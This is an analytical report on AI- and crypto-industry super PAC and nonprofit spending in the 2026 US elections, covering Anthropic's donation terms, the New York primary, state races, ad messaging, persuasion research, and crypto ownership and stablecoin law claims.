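The condition doesn't stop Anthropic's money from freeing up other donors' money for campaigns. Suppose other donors give the nonprofit $20 million, and it plans to spend $12 million on education and $8 million on campaigns. If Anthropic's $40 million pays for the education instead, the nonprofit can spend all $20 million from the other donors on campaigns. Its campaign budget would grow by $12 million without using any of Anthropic's money. Campaigns would still be only a third of its spending, below the usual limit of half.

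The nearly $10 million that went to Jobs and Democracy is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Other donors may have given that money specifically for campaigns, in which case Anthropic's gift made no difference to it. Only the nonprofit's accounts could settle the question.

The terms also don't bind Anthropic's staff. Amodei and other employees gave their own money to the Public First super PAC. In April the company registered an ordinary political action committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees will fund it voluntarily, giving up to $5,000 each per year. Many large companies have a similar committee, and the sums are small compared with $40 million.

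The condition also had little effect on Public First's reputation while nobody knew about it. In Transformer's view, the belief that Anthropic was paying for campaigns made the network look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future and could have given politicians cover to support stronger rules. A super PAC can influence politicians who only expect it to spend, so two months of mistaken press coverage may have helped Public First. Nobody has shown that any politician changed position because of the coverage.

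### The smaller funds

Several other groups joined in, on both sides.

| Group | Who pays | Aim | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's four state-level super PACs | Meta | Elect state politicians friendly to AI | $65 million planned |
| Innovation Council Action | Unknown | Promote President Trump's AI agenda | $100 million promised; no election spending on record by June 2026 |
| Building the Future | Founded by Build American AI, whose donors are unknown | Elect state and federal candidates who favour data centres | Part of $4.8 million spent in South Carolina |
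| Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, unions and parents | Stronger AI rules and workers' rights | $5 million at launch; under $400,000 in the bank at the end of June |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire | Elect Alex Bores in New York | Nearly $2 million by mid-June |

Meta budgeted $65 million for state elections, close to what all the AI super PACs together spent on congressional races. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* describes a new committee for Republicans, a new one for Democrats and two that already existed. Federal filings don't cover state races, so the national totals for AI spending leave this money out.

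Innovation Council Action has made the largest spending promise of the rival networks but has the least visible activity. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, runs it, and MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* says he doesn't plan to name its contributors. The White House was reportedly unhappy that Leading the Future also supported Democrats, and some saw the new group as the answer. But almost three months after the launch, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no spending in federal and state records. A video the group posted in April had 15 views. The group says that reports of its spending plans remain accurate.

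Larsen's role does not fit the idea of a single "tech" side. He co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's largest donors, but paid for advertising supporting a candidate who wanted stricter AI regulation. The Guardrails Alliance, which opposes what it sees as billionaires' attempts to buy elections, therefore supported the same candidate as a billionaire's super PAC.

### The New York primary

New York's 12th Congressional District, in the middle of Manhattan, is so Democratic that the primary usually decides the seat. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring, and in October 2025 Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had once worked at Palantir, entered the race to succeed him. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its top target.

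Public First was slow to spend in Bores's defence but eventually far outspent Leading the Future, which opposed him. Jobs and Democracy had spent nearly $470,000 on Bores as of the mid-April filings, according to Axios. By the primary on 23 June, the network had spent about $15 million, while Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him. The race became the most expensive House primary of the 2026 elections.

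Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won with 39% of the vote. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, was a distant third.

Published totals for AI money in the race range from $15 million to $27 million because they cover different groups and different dates:

- More than $15 million, in Michigan Public's report, counts groups linked to the two companies but predates the vote.
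- $21.3 million, from Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counts the two networks' spending for and against Bores.
- About $23 million is the sum of Sataua's figures for the same two networks.
- $27 million comes from Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, who counted $8 million against Bores and $19 million from every super PAC that Transformer classes as "pro-safety".

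The last figure is higher mainly because it includes groups outside the Public First network. It is less clear why Sledge's and Sataua's figures differ by about $1.8 million, since both describe the same two networks. The difference is close to what You Can Push Back had spent, so Sataua's rounded $15 million may include that group's spending. Outside spending of all kinds exceeded $40 million, including $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave to help Lasher.

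Rogelberg's headline describes the race as a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, a convenient shorthand that is misleading about who paid. Anthropic's terms kept its donation out of the race, and the OpenAI-linked money in Leading the Future came from the company's president and his wife.

### Who won in New York?

The candidate Leading the Future targeted lost to Lasher, who does not support the group's agenda either. Lasher also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on building data centres. On election night he told both AI camps, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

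Supporters of AI regulation argue that the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin attributed the rise to a backlash against the attack, in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, with $15 million of favourable advertising against $8 million of attacks. His rise could have come from that advertising, from voters' irritation at the attacks, or from voters learning his name in the ordinary course of the campaign, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

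It also can't show that Leading the Future beat him. Rogelberg reports that people expected Lasher to win, and Lasher had Bloomberg's money too. When reporters asked about the result, Vlasto didn't claim credit but said the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought both sides had missed their goal, since Public First couldn't say it had elected a champion of AI regulation and Leading the Future hadn't kept one out of Congress. He also thought the networks were partly trying to send a message to other politicians. If so, the message was mixed, because a legislator who writes an AI safety bill can now expect an expensive attack but also an expensive defence, which most of Fairshake's targets never had.

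### Primary win rates

Both networks had strong records in the primaries, but CNBC's figures don't separate close races from easy ones. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, two hadn't yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only Bores's.

Like Fairshake's 92%, these win counts are weak evidence of influence because, as Kovacevich noted, AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. Public First had a 91% win rate, but about $15 million of the roughly $20 million it had spent by the end of June went to Bores, who lost.

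Some smaller sums went to open seats, where they were more likely to matter. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican who won the nomination for a House seat in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Jobs and Democracy spent about $1.6 million supporting the incumbent Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman from North Carolina who won her primary. Neither win is strong evidence by itself that the spending mattered.

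### November

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. They had spent $55.5 million of that by mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

The two networks mostly stayed away from the races that would decide who controlled Congress. In late October, Sledge found in The Intercept that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, though its network had reported $34 million in cash. It ended up spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

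Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. Public Citizen campaigns against this kind of spending, but his explanation is plausible, because candidates were attacking their opponents over AI money. Another, more ordinary explanation is that a network that wants friends in both parties has a reason to avoid the races that decide control of Congress, where helping one side makes an enemy of the other. It can win goodwill without that risk by funding candidates in safe seats.

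These are the results in four of the races that Sataua counts among the most competitive:

| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Annie Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None reported | Flint conceded to Sam Forstag (D), who led 51.5% to 45.7% |
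| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None reported | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

The two networks opposed each other again in Florida's 25th District, on a smaller scale than in New York. This time, the group that favours stronger safeguards supported the Republican. Kovacevich had said in June that it was hard to imagine another battle like New York's, and he was right about the scale.

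Public First deserves little of the credit for its success in Nebraska. Defending Our Values spent about $250,000 of Public First's money supporting Ricketts before the May primary, while Fairshake's network spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

### South Carolina

South Carolina was the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million over the whole campaign supporting Darline Graham, whose brother Lindsey, the state's longtime Republican senator, died in office. She was already a senator when she beat Representative Ralph Norman in the Republican primary on 25 August, with $1 million of help from a clean energy super PAC, according to Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win*.

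Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that rarely elects Democrats. Andrews clearly thought AI money was worth attacking, but this doesn't show that it cost Graham the seat. Democrats also won Republican-held Senate seats in Ohio and North Carolina that night.

The $4.8 million spent on this race is by itself about 6% of the $79 million AI total, which is more than Sledge's 5%. Both figures can be right, because Sledge's count stopped before the last week and some of the South Carolina money went to the August primary. His figure also depends on which races independent raters considered contested in October. Even doubling the 5% would leave 90% of the money elsewhere, so his broad finding holds.

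### How each side read the night

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The South Carolina loss and Leading the Future's decision to leave so much money unspent support that claim. But Public First's largest bet of the year had already failed in June, and Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either AI camp lost, including Public First's own candidate in Florida. Voters were rejecting Republicans that night, and nobody has shown that AI policy decided any of these seats.

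Leading the Future's best defence, which Fairshake also uses, is that most of its candidates won and will be in office when Congress writes AI legislation. White gives that argument little weight. She found that the two industries' super PACs won every race in which their candidate was a safe bet, but that most of their spending on close contests went to losers. Her figures for crypto are more detailed than those for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president is among Leading the Future's biggest donors.

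### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's filings show who gave the money and which candidates it was meant to support or oppose, but they show much less about who received it.

On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against American Mission and Think Big. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to a single company set up shortly after the super PAC, and by then the payments came to more than $10 million for the year. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their official addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

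A super PAC can normally report a payment to a consultant without listing everyone the consultant then pays. The dispute is over whether these companies are really consultants. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) says that neither appears to be a genuine, arm's-length vendor, and that their purpose is to hide the super PACs' spending. If that is right, the public can't see which firms made the advertisements or sent the messages, what they charged, or whether any of the money went to people connected with the network.

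The practice continued after the complaint. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept put the total at more than $30 million by late October, and Leading the Future didn't respond to its request for comment. The claim was still an allegation at that point. Federal law lets a complainant sue if the FEC hasn't acted within 120 days, and that period ended in early September.

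Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the law that allows super PACs, so it has a reason to choose prominent targets. But the shared registration date and the 90% figure come from public records. Leading the Future could also easily answer the complaint by naming the firms that did the work.

### State races and 2027

States have passed most of the AI laws that these companies care about, so the industry is spending on state politics. Leading the Future sent $3 million to a Florida committee in the first quarter of 2026 and funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor. Meta is backing super PACs in Texas and California, including one it shares with Google that focuses on California's legislature.

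In at least one Republican state, a candidate opposed the AI industry and still won. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his state Senate race in June. This is only one state legislative race, but it shows that AI money does not frighten everyone it is aimed at.

The next fight is over data centres. At the end of August, Build American AI announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and launched Building the Future, the super PAC that later spent in South Carolina. *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (Moore, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans large data centres in two of those states, including a $15 billion site in Port Washington, Wisconsin. The Data Center Coalition, the largest trade association for companies that build and run data centres, also funds local advocacy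 groups in eight states.

Build American AI said its campaign would expand as state legislatures draft bills for their 2027 sessions (Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026)). Leading the Future itself had just over $20 million left after the midterms. Public First Action can also keep operating after the election, because Anthropic's $40 million was not meant for elections. The nonprofit can spend whatever is left of it on the debate over a federal AI law when the new Congress meets in January.

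## What the advertisements say, and whether they persuade

Crypto and AI super PACs spend mostly on advertising, and very little of it mentions crypto or AI. In the best count, *No crypto talk in the election ads crypto paid for* (2024), Axios reviewed 59 advertisements that Fairshake and its two affiliates ran between 1 September and 24 October. None mentioned cryptocurrency or blockchain, the technology behind it. They covered inflation, immigration, health care and the rivalry with China. In Ohio, Fairshake's Republican arm told voters that Bernie Moreno would protect Social Security. In Michigan, its Democratic arm praised Elissa Slotkin on border security.

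The evidence on AI is similar but less exact. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), written for the investigative group Bellingcat, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the two AI networks and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. The Texas Tribune found that most AI super PAC advertising in Texas didn't mention it either.

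### Three advertisements

| Candidate | Sponsor | What voters heard | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaal Bowman, Democrat, New York, 2024 | Fairshake (crypto) | Decency has gone from his New York | About $2 million | Lost his primary |
| Steven Horsford, Democrat, Nevada, 2024 | Fairshake (crypto) | Union jobs and $35 insulin | Nearly $2 million, for several advertisements | Re-elected |
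| Chris Gober, Republican, Texas, 2026 | American Mission (AI) | A "MAGA warrior" | About $372,000 in airtime | Won his primary |

Fairshake's advertisement against Bowman opened with a narrator asking, "What happened to decency? It's gone in Jamaal Bowman's New York." Fairshake's real objection was to his votes against the House's main crypto bill and against overturning an SEC policy on crypto accounting. After Bowman lost, Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told the Washington Examiner that Bowman had fought clear rules for crypto and "tonight he's looking for a new job" (*Crypto giants amass political capital after backing winning primary candidates* (2024)). Fairshake had not made that argument to Bowman's constituents, and AIPAC had spent far more against him than Fairshake had.

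Newsio (2024) reposted CNBC's November 2024 report on the Nevada case. Horsford had voted for some of the industry's main bills. Viewers of a 30-second commercial heard that he "capped insulin prices at $35 a month" and had worked several jobs to help support his mother and siblings. The commercial ended with a notice that Fairshake was responsible for the content, which would mean nothing to a viewer who didn't know what Fairshake was. According to White, crypto committees spent about $1 million more on Horsford in 2026, by which time he had voted for both of the industry's priority bills.

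The Gober advertisement came closest to mentioning technology, citing his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". It otherwise described him as a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". American Mission had spent about $747,000 on his primary by late February and paid for nearly half of all advertising on his behalf.

Think Big, American Mission's Democratic counterpart, told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". The same donors were therefore paying to praise one candidate for supporting Trump's movement and another for resisting it. In Texas, two Public First affiliates, Defending Our Values and Jobs and Democracy, likewise ran advertisements for a Republican and a Democrat that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

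In North Carolina, Jobs and Democracy's advertisements for Valerie Foushee presented her as an opponent of Trump and of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, and none mentioned AI, according to The Nation (2026). The article's writer works with a group that backed Foushee's opponent, but Koltai's findings are consistent with this account. Although Public First asks AI companies to be more transparent, it tells voters little in its campaign advertising about why it is spending money.

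None of this advertising would have stood out, since 57% of all federal campaign airings in this election cycle featured Trump, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living*.

### What silence achieves

Matthew Erickson, a partner at the political messaging firm 76Words, told Axios that the crypto advertisements reflect how industries approach elections: they want their allies to win, and persuading voters about their legislative goals is a separate task. He called this "a banal fact" of political communication. Cody Carbone of the Digital Chamber, a crypto advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that crypto was "still a little intimidating for folks". An advertisement about insulin will probably win more votes than one about how the SEC classifies digital tokens.

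Legislators get a different message. Super PACs must report large independent expenditures to the FEC within a day or two, and political professionals read the reports. Statements like Vlasto's make the motive clear. Voters can read the same filings, but they would have to look up names such as "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values".

An advertisement may also work better when its sponsor is unfamiliar. In an experiment reported in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015), attack advertisements from unknown groups were more effective than similar ones from a candidate. Telling people who the groups' donors were removed the advantage.

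The advertisers can fairly reply that leaving out the sponsor's interest doesn't make an advertisement false, and that anyone who wants the information can find it. Many candidates supported by AI super PACs discuss the technology on their websites. Jessica Steinmann, a Texas Republican backed by American Mission, has separate sections on AI and crypto.

Bowman's defeat does not show whether New Yorkers wanted looser crypto rules, because Fairshake's advertisements did not mention crypto. An advertisement about decency also cannot make people more or less worried about losing money on crypto, so if the companies want to change how people see the risks, they have to do it some other way.

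### The campaigns that do name AI

The AI nonprofits talk about the technology openly. Ecarma (2026) reports in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* that Build American AI, the nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, told social media users that "data centers are not evil" and called them "job providers". Ecarma's newsletter, Oligarch Watch, is openly hostile to the group, but the quoted words are the group's own.

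By the end of August the nonprofit's data centre campaign had a more careful message. It said the country should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It also praised the governor of Texas for making data centres pay their own infrastructure costs, according to Axios. The change was sensible, because someone worried about an electricity bill is probably more likely to be reassured by hearing that data centres will pay these costs than by hearing that they aren't evil.

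Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid over more than a year to promote articles. Most of the articles favoured the AI industry, for example by defending chip sales to China or attacking "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns had connections to Innovation Council Action.

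Model Republic has links to The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' conduct. The word "probably" also matters, because the labelled post is good evidence that Build American AI paid for at least some promotion but doesn't show that the group paid for the rest.

Public First Action's issue advertising also mentions AI. For example, it asked New Jersey viewers to call Josh Gottheimer about safeguards. On its website, the group calls for protecting whistleblowers who expose "dangerous activity by AI companies", letting states keep their power to regulate, and giving the authorities advance notice of what the most advanced developers are doing.

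The two sides use many of the same themes:

| Theme | Groups and candidates favouring lighter rules | Groups and candidates favouring stronger rules |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Data centres create them | AI threatens them, and workers need rights |
| China | Regulation and energy limits would let China win | Export controls on chips would keep China behind |
| Innovation | State-by-state rules stifle it | Safeguards are compatible with it |
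| Danger | "Doomers" exaggerate it | AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks |
| Local costs | Companies can pay their own way | Residents get higher bills, and companies get tax breaks |

China is the most flexible of these themes. Jace Yarbrough, a Republican backed by American Mission, told The Texas Tribune that tying America's hands on energy "gives China the advantage". Colin Allred, a Democrat backed by Jobs and Democracy, proposes to win the race with China through export controls on semiconductors. Innovation is almost as flexible a theme. Alex Mealer, a Republican backed by Public First, says she wants uniform national rules with safeguards that still allow innovation, a message that would also suit Leading the Future.

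### Data centres on the air

Candidates and other groups have been more willing than the AI super PACs to bring up data centres. Mentions of data centres in political advertisements rose from a handful in January 2026 to 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August, according to MPR News (2026). Democrats ran 127 advertisements on the subject and Republicans 67, mostly in states with competitive races.

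The tracking firm AdImpact reports lower numbers. Its *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) lists 42 different broadcast advertisements focused on data centres from January to June, then 55 in July and August. AdImpact's numbers are probably lower because they cover only broadcast advertisements that focus on the subject, not every mention.

Those 55 advertisements came from 46 advertisers, so they look like the work of dozens of campaigns that noticed the same thing about their voters, rather than a single network's campaign. AdImpact put total broadcast spending on the subject at $7.6 million, which is tiny compared with the more than $11 billion spent on all political advertising by late October.

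### What the public thinks of AI

An AI super PAC would rather talk about subjects other than AI because Americans were already wary of the technology before Leading the Future launched. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development.

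The 2026 polls are at least as bad for the industry, though the questions differ:

- In June, Reuters/Ipsos found that 77% were concerned about data centres raising electricity costs. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans would oppose one in their community.
- Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area.
- In September, CNN found that more than 75% had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites this poll and Gallup's.

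AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in the same election cycle. Most of their advertisements weren't about AI, so there is no reason to expect that they improved its reputation. The nonprofits did try to improve it, but these polls show no sign that they succeeded. They may have kept opinion from getting even worse, but polls that used different questions at different times can't show whether they did.

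Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines more among voters than in Congress. Newsweek scores each member's attitude from one (sceptic) to five (booster), and Rouhandeh reports averages of 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. A Republican who sides with the party could be at odds with half of its voters, which gives Democrats a good reason to raise the issue.

### Can advertising change votes?

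The best evidence is that campaign advertising changes very few votes in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 40 existing field experiments and added nine new ones. In a field experiment, researchers work with a real campaign to contact a random group of voters, then compare them with voters who were not contacted. The average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Most of the experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and post, and few tested television or online advertising, so the result is a less certain guide to the effect of super PAC advertising.

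*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants watched either a real campaign advertisement or something unrelated. A single advertisement moved their rating of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and their voting intention by about 0.7 percentage points, the latter too small to distinguish from zero. Attack advertisements worked no better than positive ones, and advertisements from outside groups worked no better than those from candidates.

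Moreno won Ohio's 2024 Senate race by a margin that about 103,000 switched votes would have erased. If every voter had seen one Fairshake-funded advertisement, and its effect had matched the average in the 2016 experiments and lasted until polling day, about 40,000 would have switched. Repeated viewing could raise that number, but Brown's side was advertising too, and the effects fade. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues randomised about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas and found strong effects on voters' preferences that decayed rapidly.

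Kalla and Broockman did find that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. A Democrat who knows nothing about the candidates can vote by party in November but not in a Democratic primary, where a few facts about insulin or decency may be most of what the voter has to go on. Primary candidates are also usually less well known, and there is less competing advertising. A single committee could pay for nearly half of Gober's advertising, which would be much harder in a close Senate race in November.

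Researchers have run far fewer experiments in primaries, so it is uncertain how much larger the effects are there. Coppock and colleagues found no great difference in effects between the primary and general election seasons of 2016, although most of the advertisements they tested were about famous presidential candidates. Even so, a committee that outspends everyone else in a close House primary has a real chance of changing the result.

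Arguments about policy may persuade people more than advertisements about candidates do. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had people read opinion articles on five policy questions. The articles moved readers' views by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the effect lasted at least a month. As a share of the scale, that is more than six times the effect of a 2016 campaign advertisement on a candidate's rating.

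This makes the nonprofits' work, including articles promoted by influencers, a more plausible way to change minds about AI than anything the super PACs broadcast. But the participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, and most people scroll past such articles. Many people also have firmer views about a data centre near their home than about an unfamiliar policy question.

### Backfire

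When a sponsor leaves AI out of its advertisements, the other side can still raise it. In South Carolina, Darline Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her opponent, Annie Andrews, set up a website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), that put Graham's words next to a section headed "Follow the money". The site named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as funders of the super PAC helping Graham.

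A group called Government That Works PAC then ran an advertisement using the same nickname, in which the narrator said that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". Rouhandeh calls it a dark money group, meaning one that doesn't reveal its donors. Viewers therefore learned who was paying for Graham's advertisements, but not who had paid for this one.

The race was tied at 48% in a New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October, days before Andrews won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published in Time, credits voters' anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. That is plausible in South Carolina, but Graham had defended data centres in her own words, so Andrews could have attacked her without the AI money. The money gave voters reason to suspect her motives. The industry's committees kept spending after the site appeared,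 so they don't seem to have thought their help was hurting her.

Crypto-funded advertisements drew a similar response in Illinois. Fairshake's advertisements linked Juliana Stratton to Mike Madigan, the state's convicted former House speaker, and didn't mention crypto, according to Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois* (2026). Stratton's campaign accused her rival, Raja Krishnamoorthi, of benefiting from a "MAGA super PAC", and she won by nearly eight points.

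In New York, Nathan Calvin claimed that the attacks on Alex Bores helped him, which fits the same pattern, though Bores still lost. Axios observed that a year of industry fundraising and spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, even though the networks' advertisements mostly avoid it.

Attacks over data centres can also fail. In Utah's Republican primary, Karianne Lisonbee made Representative Blake Moore's position on a huge proposed data centre a central issue. Moore won without opposing the project. He said data centres mattered for national security and that local people should have a say over water.

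## Checking the claims made for crypto and AI

Crypto and AI companies mostly keep their products out of election advertising, but they and their allies make specific claims to legislators and reporters. Crypto groups say that tens of millions of Americans own crypto and vote with it in mind, and that new rules protect them. AI investors warn that a patchwork of state laws will slow American developers and help China. Groups that want stronger AI safeguards also make claims about public opinion, their opponents and what their bills would achieve.

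### How many Americans own crypto?

The highest figure comes from the National Cryptocurrency Association's *One in Four U.S. Adults Now Use Crypto* (2026), which puts the number of owners at over 67 million, up 12 million in a year. The association is a nonprofit that wants Americans to understand and use crypto. It and the Harris Poll surveyed 10,000 people who already held crypto. Such a survey can show what holders do with their coins, but estimating the share of all adults who own crypto requires a sample of all adults.

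The Federal Reserve surveys such a sample every year. Its *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports that 10% of adults used crypto in 2025, down from 12% in 2021, and that 9% bought it or held it as an investment. The Fed warns that the survey could overstate the use of new technology because it runs online, so its method isn't an obvious reason for the low number.

Faverio (2026), in *About 1 in 5 Americans have used crypto*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults in which 19% had ever invested in, traded or used a cryptocurrency. If 67 million people are a quarter of all adults, the figures compare like this:

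| Source | Who counts | Share of adults | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cryptocurrency Association, 2026 | Owners | 25% | 67 million |
| Coinbase and Stand With Crypto | Owners | About 20% | 52 million |
| Pew, January 2026 | Anyone who has ever used it | 19% | About 51 million |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | Anyone who used it in the past year | 10% | About 27 million |
| Federal Reserve, 2025 | Anyone who bought it or held it as an investment in the past year | 9% | About 24 million |

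The 67 million figure is very hard to believe, because it would mean more people own crypto now than Pew found had ever used it. The 52 million figure is close to Pew's, but Pew's total includes people who bought bitcoin and sold it years ago. The Fed's data support only about half of the 52 million as current owners.

Coinbase was using the 52 million figure by May 2024, when the Fed's latest survey showed 7% of adults buying or holding crypto (Kitco's *Crypto adoption* (2024)). White, in *Crypto industry inflates crypto ownership by as much as 250%*, objects that legislators repeat such numbers to justify their actions. She cites a 2022 announcement of a crypto bill in which Senators Pat Toomey and Kyrsten Sinema put the share of Americans "holding or using crypto" at one in five. White's 250% compares the Fed's number with the highest industry poll she found, so it reflects the largest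 gap rather than a typical one.

### The crypto voter

Stand With Crypto says it wants to turn those 52 million owners into "a powerful and unified voting bloc". According to Punchbowl News' *On the hunt for the crypto faithful*, the group's one problem since its launch has been proving that those voters exist.

A poll that Focaldata ran for Coinbase seems to find voters who would choose a candidate based on crypto policy. Mueller (2026), in *Crypto industry poll touts benefits of its top Hill priority*, reports that 36% of Americans said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the industry's bill overhauling crypto regulation. But people can easily say this about a dozen issues and still vote based on food prices.

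Crypto does much worse when pollsters rank it against other issues. Tradebytes' *Crypto is at bottom of US voters' priorities* (2026) summarises a CoinDesk poll in which 36% put the cost of living first among their concerns. Only 3% called crypto the most important issue in the 2026 election, though another 22% called it important.

Even among people who have traded crypto, few seem to vote on it. The crypto exchange MEXC reported on a poll in which 19% of respondents had traded digital assets. Of those traders, 7%, or about 1.3% of all respondents, said a candidate's position on crypto would influence their vote. White notes in *The President's Council of Podcasters* that Stand With Crypto's own poll found little enthusiasm among its activists.

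The best argument that crypto voters matter is that a small group can have influence if it cares enough. Representative Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, conceded that most voters don't care about digital assets but said that "those who do care a lot". In a very close race, 1.3% of voters could decide the result if they voted the same way, but crypto users are divided between the parties. Pew found that 22% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats have used crypto.

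### Do the new rules protect consumers?

President Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025. It regulates stablecoins, which are digital tokens that the issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount, usually one dollar. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) claims that the law protects consumers through strong reserve requirements, monthly disclosures and strict marketing rules. The Senate Banking Committee adds that holders get paid before all other creditors if an issuer goes bankrupt.

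The text of the act, *119th Congress Public Law 27*, supports much of this. An issuer must hold at least one dollar of reserves for every dollar of coins, in cash, bank deposits, Treasury debt due within 93 days, and similar assets. It can reuse those reserves only for a few listed purposes. Every month, an accounting firm must examine the issuer's reserve report, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify it. Knowingly certifying a false report carries criminal penalties. An issuer that follows these rules should nearly always be able to repay its customers.

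The protection is weaker if the issuer fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) notes that stablecoins, unlike bank deposits, have no federal insurance, and that issuers are exempt from the capital standards for traditional banks. Capital is a company's own money, which absorbs losses before customers do. The act also bars regulators from requiring more capital than an issuer needs to keep operating.

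Klaros' *A little short of GENIUS* explains why the cushion matters. Some issuers will be uninsured banks, which generally can't go through ordinary bankruptcy, and nobody has tested the alternative process. Klaros thinks holders would probably get all their money back only if the bank had enough assets besides the reserves. Suppose a failed bank has issued $100 million of coins and its only assets are $100 million in reserves. If winding it up costs $3 million, the holders could end up with $97 million.

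Adam Levitin, a law professor, called the bill's insolvency provisions "an absolute mess" in DL News. John McCarthy, the general counsel of the crypto company Morpho Labs, answered that the bill put holders first, which involves trade-offs. McCarthy is right that having priority is better than what crypto customers had before.

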